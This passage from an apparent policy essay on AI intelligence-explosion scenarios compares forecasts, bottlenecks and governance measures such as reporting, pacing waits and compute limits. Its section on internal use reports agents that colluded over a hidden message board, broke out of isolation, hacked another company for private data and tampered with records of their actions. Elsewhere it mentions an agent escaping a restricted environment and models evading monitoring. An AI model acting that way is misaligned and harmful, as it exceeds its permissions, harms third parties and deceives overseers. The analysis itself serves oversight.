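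| Lifland | About two years from automated coding to superintelligence, possibly over ten | Better research taste may overcome the shortage of experiments, and hardware helps if it doesn't | Very fast explosions became less likely once the model included training time |
| GATE | AGI in 2034 | Software, hardware and investment reinforce one another | An earlier model of this type moved from 2040 to around 2030 |
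| Erdil | All remote work automated by about 2045 | Progress needs far more compute and data | – |
| Ord | Transformative AI in 2038 | Progress may need rare ideas, and AI needs experience on the job | – |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | No date | People and organisations set the pace | – |

The dates refer to different milestones, so they can't simply be ranked from early to late. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and Ord's of 2038 are compatible if AI takes a decade to transform the world after AI research is automated.

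### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, such as managing a hospital or negotiating a contract, which matter to the economy but don't feed back. Broad capabilities can therefore keep improving at their old pace while the software loop accelerates.

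In the example below, software efficiency doubles more and more often, but each doubling adds less to an index of broad capability.

| Year | Doublings of software efficiency | Broad gain from each doubling | Total broad gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 2 | 4 | 3 points | 12 points |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 points | 12 points |

AI researchers would see efficiency explode, while everyone else would see steady improvement. Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if the pace of efficiency doublings rose faster than the capability gain from each doubling shrank.

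The gains could shrink because useful feedback is much easier to get on some tasks than on others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can change a training method, measure the result and quickly try again. In biology, they may have to wait for slow, expensive and unreliable experiments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan already see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields.

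Ord gives another reason for a gap. A new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but not yet ready to run Apple. It would have no experience of a company's culture and no track record to earn colleagues' trust. Ord estimates that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could help by pooling what they learn, but some experience, such as working through a recession, depends on events that have yet to happen.

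Narrow progress might also turn into broad progress suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve test scores could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. That would remove much of the need for specialized training data in each field. The AI Futures Project relies on a link of this kind when it uses AI's research ability to calculate when AI will match experts at everything. It describes this step as very rough.

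Businesses are not planning for a broad acceleration. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over three years. Executives know how slowly their own companies change, though they have no special insight into AI research.

### Observations that would favour one route

The clearest evidence would come from a laboratory whose compute for experiments stayed flat while its AI workforce kept growing. If AI did nearly all the research there, then with the returns that Chan and colleagues use, software efficiency would double in 4.5 months, then in 3.4 and then in 2.6, so three doublings would take less than a year. On the compute-bottlenecked account, the doubling time would drop once, when AI took over the work, and then lengthen. Keeping total compute flat wouldn't be enough for this test, because a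 company could still move chips from other uses to experiments.

Gains that transfer reliably from small experiments to large training runs would also favour the software-only account, but only if the necessary experiments kept getting smaller relative to the final run. A company could check this by recording, for each new method, the smallest experiment that correctly predicted whether it would work at full scale, and seeing whether that experiment shrank from a hundredth of the final run to a thousandth and then a ten-thousandth.

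How companies divide their research budgets is also evidence of whether AI labour can replace experiments. If it can, companies will spend a growing share on running AI researchers as AI labour gets cheaper. If it can't, experiments will take a growing share because they will limit research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and have asked AI companies to publish the split.

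The order of events matters most for judging the hardware-limited account. That account would look right if software progress surged, faded and then picked up again only after the computing power of the chips sold began doubling much faster than its current pace of about every nine months. If AI progress became several times faster while that pace held, software would be the likely cause.

Revenue could help show whether an acceleration was broad. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. If the index rose by 30 points in a year, revenue would grow a hundredfold under the same relationship. If revenue grew only tenfold, that would suggest that the extra points came from abilities customers don't need, although a shortage of chips to serve those customers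 could also limit revenue.

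## Which safety measures suit which route?

A safety measure can slow or steer an intelligence explosion only if someone can apply it in time to an input the explosion depends on. The routes differ in how much warning they give, who controls the scarce input and how much outsiders can see.

| Account | Likely warning | Who controls the scarce input | What outsiders could see or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
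| Software-only | Months, with most of the signs inside AI companies | The few companies that own the best algorithms and the most chips | Very little without access to the companies |
| Compute-bottlenecked | A surge in software progress, then a wait for chips | Owners and sellers of chips | Chip sales, data centres and their electricity use |
| Hardware-limited | Years | Chip suppliers, then mining, energy and construction firms | Building sites, equipment orders and power plants |

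### Who would hold power?

Davidson and colleagues argue that the more industries an explosion depends on, the more widely it would spread power. The owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, which has most AI chips, and a single company might pull far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, builders and power companies too, so countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, might play a larger part. Davidson and colleagues think this could favour authoritarian countries over democratic ones.

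The argument is more convincing about how an explosion would start than about how it would end. If two countries began with equal industrial capacity, and one doubled it every 12 months and the other every 18, the first would have four times as much as the second after six years. Power could also stay spread across many countries while most people in them lost it. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of government could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and a full-stack explosion would automate far more than government work.

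ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines would give the Netherlands great influence over an explosion that needed new chip factories, but almost none over one that used only existing chips. The order of events also matters, because if a software explosion came first, the leading company could have far more capable AI before it needed anything from its suppliers.

However, rivals might copy the leader's methods. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. During an intelligence explosion, though, four months could bring as much progress as years would at today's pace.

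Governments are a stronger check, because they can inspect or shut down the data centres on their territory. But relying on them may only move power from a company to a state. Chan and colleagues point out that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first.

### Looking inside the companies

Companies use new AI systems internally before they release them, so they could automate most of their research before outsiders noticed. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report. The rules they cite include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

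Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on three subjects:

- To show how likely an explosion is, companies would report what holds their research back and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
- To reveal one that has started, they would report how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
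- To show how well people remain in control, they would report how they supervise AI researchers, how they decide to use them more widely, and any incidents.

Ord would add generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These should be easy to report, since a company knows when it starts training a model and when it starts using that model in its research.

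Ord also cautions against expecting a clear warning, because tiny differences near the threshold determine what happens next and the available measurements are rough. A law triggered only when measured r rose above 1 could easily take effect too early, too late or not at all.

Anthropic voluntarily reports the share of its research that AI leads, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

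METR's assessment of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. As Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but its agreement with METR let METR disclose that it had relied on redacted material and describe some of it in general terms. The public can't check the estimate, but a regulator with a legal right to the unredacted version could.

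Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

An incident in 2026 shows why internal use matters. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues suggest confining some automated research to networks with no outside connection. That would make escape harder, but it wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from passing on its faults to a successor it helps build.

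### Limiting the pace of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a compulsory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

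The effect of a delay depends on how fast the software loop runs. Suppose each round of improvement takes 30 days and makes AI 30 percent more capable.

| Wait after each round | Rounds per year | Capability gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 24-fold |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 9-fold |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 2.9-fold |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 2.2-fold |

If a round takes 90 days, the 14-day wait matters much less, cutting the number of rounds from about four a year to three and a half. The rule therefore has more effect as the loop speeds up. It also sets a minimum time per round that better software can't reduce.

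The table probably overstates the slowdown, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait. A company could also make fewer, larger improvements. A government could prevent that by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which is another option Chan and colleagues list.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

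In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for companies that break the rules.

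A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because perplexity improves with better training methods as well as with more chips. But such a limit ignores what a model learns after initial training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, raised this problem. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same *loss*, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

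Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. And they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections matter most on the software route. Improvements made after initial training have the shortest delays, so a perplexity limit would leave the fastest part of the software loop unrestricted. Kaplan also wants companies to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The speedup is the most relevant to an explosion, but companies and outside researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

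Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company may well benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. Voluntary restraint also costs companies money. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

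### Controlling computing power

Limits on chips, such as a government halving the number available to a company that has automated all its research, are much more effective if experiments are the bottleneck.

On the software-only account, halving the number of chips halves the number of AI researchers they can run. In the Jones equation, this divides the pace of progress by 2^λ but leaves r unchanged. If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, a thousandfold improvement that would have taken 19 months would take 38, but progress would still accelerate.

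On the compute-bottlenecked account, the company's maximum research speed is proportional to its experimental compute. If unlimited AI labour could at most double the old pace, halving the compute for experiments would limit research to its pace before automation, however many AI researchers the company added.

Most existing rules use training compute to decide which models they cover, rather than limiting chips in this way. As software improves, equally capable models can fall below these thresholds. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. If automated research made efficiency triple four times a year, the same model would need only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after one year.

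This is already a practical problem. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. But Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI development.

New training methods weaken the thresholds further. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on the scale of initial training just as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI says that extra compute probably improves current models more when companies use it to teach them to reason.

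A threshold for individual training runs also doesn't count the compute that companies use for experiments. On the compute-bottlenecked account, limiting the total compute a company uses for research would make more sense. Better software wouldn't make this limit less effective if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Governments would need to know what data centres were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest more oversight of those that run automated research, with options to pause specific work.

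Export controls restrict which countries can get chips. Controls on shipments alone leave a gap, because a company can rent chips in another country's data centres without importing any. Closing the gap requires controlling remote use as well.

If a company released models less often after losing access to chips, that would only weakly support the compute-bottlenecked account, because the company might lack compute for training rather than for experiments.

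Export controls don't take away chips that a country's companies already own, and on the software-only account those chips might be enough for an explosion. On the hardware-limited account, the controls would slow a country at first but give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. He and Amodei both think the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions at home.

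### Factories and competition between countries

If an intelligence explosion needed new chip factories, outsiders would have years of warning, because satellite images, electricity use and orders for lithography machines would show the expansion before the chips arrived. Governments could slow it by refusing building permits, grid connections or export licences.

On the gradual path, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, but Davidson and colleagues expect doubling times eventually to fall to months or less. They note that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days, though machines that make general-purpose chips may never match that. A government that waited for alarming growth could therefore lose most of its warning time.

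The biggest difficulty is competition. If one country stops building for a year while an equal-sized rival doubles its industry, it ends up half the rival's size and stays that way if both then grow at the same rate. Countries with weak safety and environmental rules could gain an advantage. Any agreement would also need to include more countries than on the software route.

Checking compliance should be easier, though, because a chip factory is hard to hide, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on verification, sharing information about incidents and running war games. They also want countries to make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research.

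### Would safety research keep up?

Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to reduce the risks. Ord expects work on those risks to speed up less than AI development does.

Chan and colleagues think the balance between attack and defence depends on the field. In cybersecurity, both are largely digital, so AI might speed them up about equally, although human procedures could still delay the defenders. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. But viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

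A software explosion would also provide plenty of AI labour for safety research. However, AI learns fastest from tasks with clear scores, and the speed of a training program is much easier to score than the trustworthiness of a model. Some safety work also takes a fixed amount of time. If evaluators need 60 days to study how a model behaves in use and a new model arrives every 30 days, the company will be two models ahead by the time they finish.

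If experiments are the bottleneck, safety and capability researchers compete for the same chips. If a company raised its safety team's share of experimental compute from 5 to 10 percent, the maximum pace of its safety research would double, while that of its other research would fall by only about 5 percent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with compute allocations, tax incentives and prizes. On this account, compute allocations would help far more than money for extra AI labour.

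The hardware-limited route gives safety researchers the best conditions, because they could use plentiful AI labour to study existing models for years while new chip factories were under construction. They might still miss dangers that appear only in more capable models.

### Acting on the wrong account

Governments that expect a hardware-limited explosion might wait for a building boom before acting, and a software explosion could be over before they pass any laws. Relying on chip controls could also be a mistake, because they would delay a software explosion without stopping it.

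Preparing for a software explosion that never comes would also do harm. Tight restrictions on automated research could delay cures and other benefits. Even short delays can matter to patients. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Emergency powers can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

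A pause can make a later explosion faster. If a company stops automated research for a year while its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, it can restart with 2.5 times as many AI researchers. If λ is 1, its software would then improve 2.5 times as fast as it would have a year earlier. A pause aimed at the software loop therefore works better if it also limits how many chips companies accumulate.

Missing a software explosion looks like the worst of these mistakes, because there might be no time to correct it. This is a good reason to start early with measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting, but a weaker reason to give governments broad, permanent control over research. Governments could prepare stricter limits in advance and apply them only if several independent signs pointed to an explosion, since no single measurement is reliable enough.

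### Measures that help on every route

Reporting on how companies divide their research spending would help on any route, because it would show which route AI development was following. Embedded auditors would help for the same reason, and on the hardware-limited route they could also check what a company was doing with its new chips.

Some preparations don't depend on where the explosion comes from. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a loss of control or a collapse in employment, and medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. They also suggest preserving checks on power by legally limiting how governments use AI and by giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses. Such safeguards can take years to establish, and a software explosion may not leave that much time.

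Legal liability can also apply on every route. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI safety laws, and he wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doesn't think liability alone is enough. In a fast explosion, liability would have to work mainly as a deterrent, because lawsuits take years.
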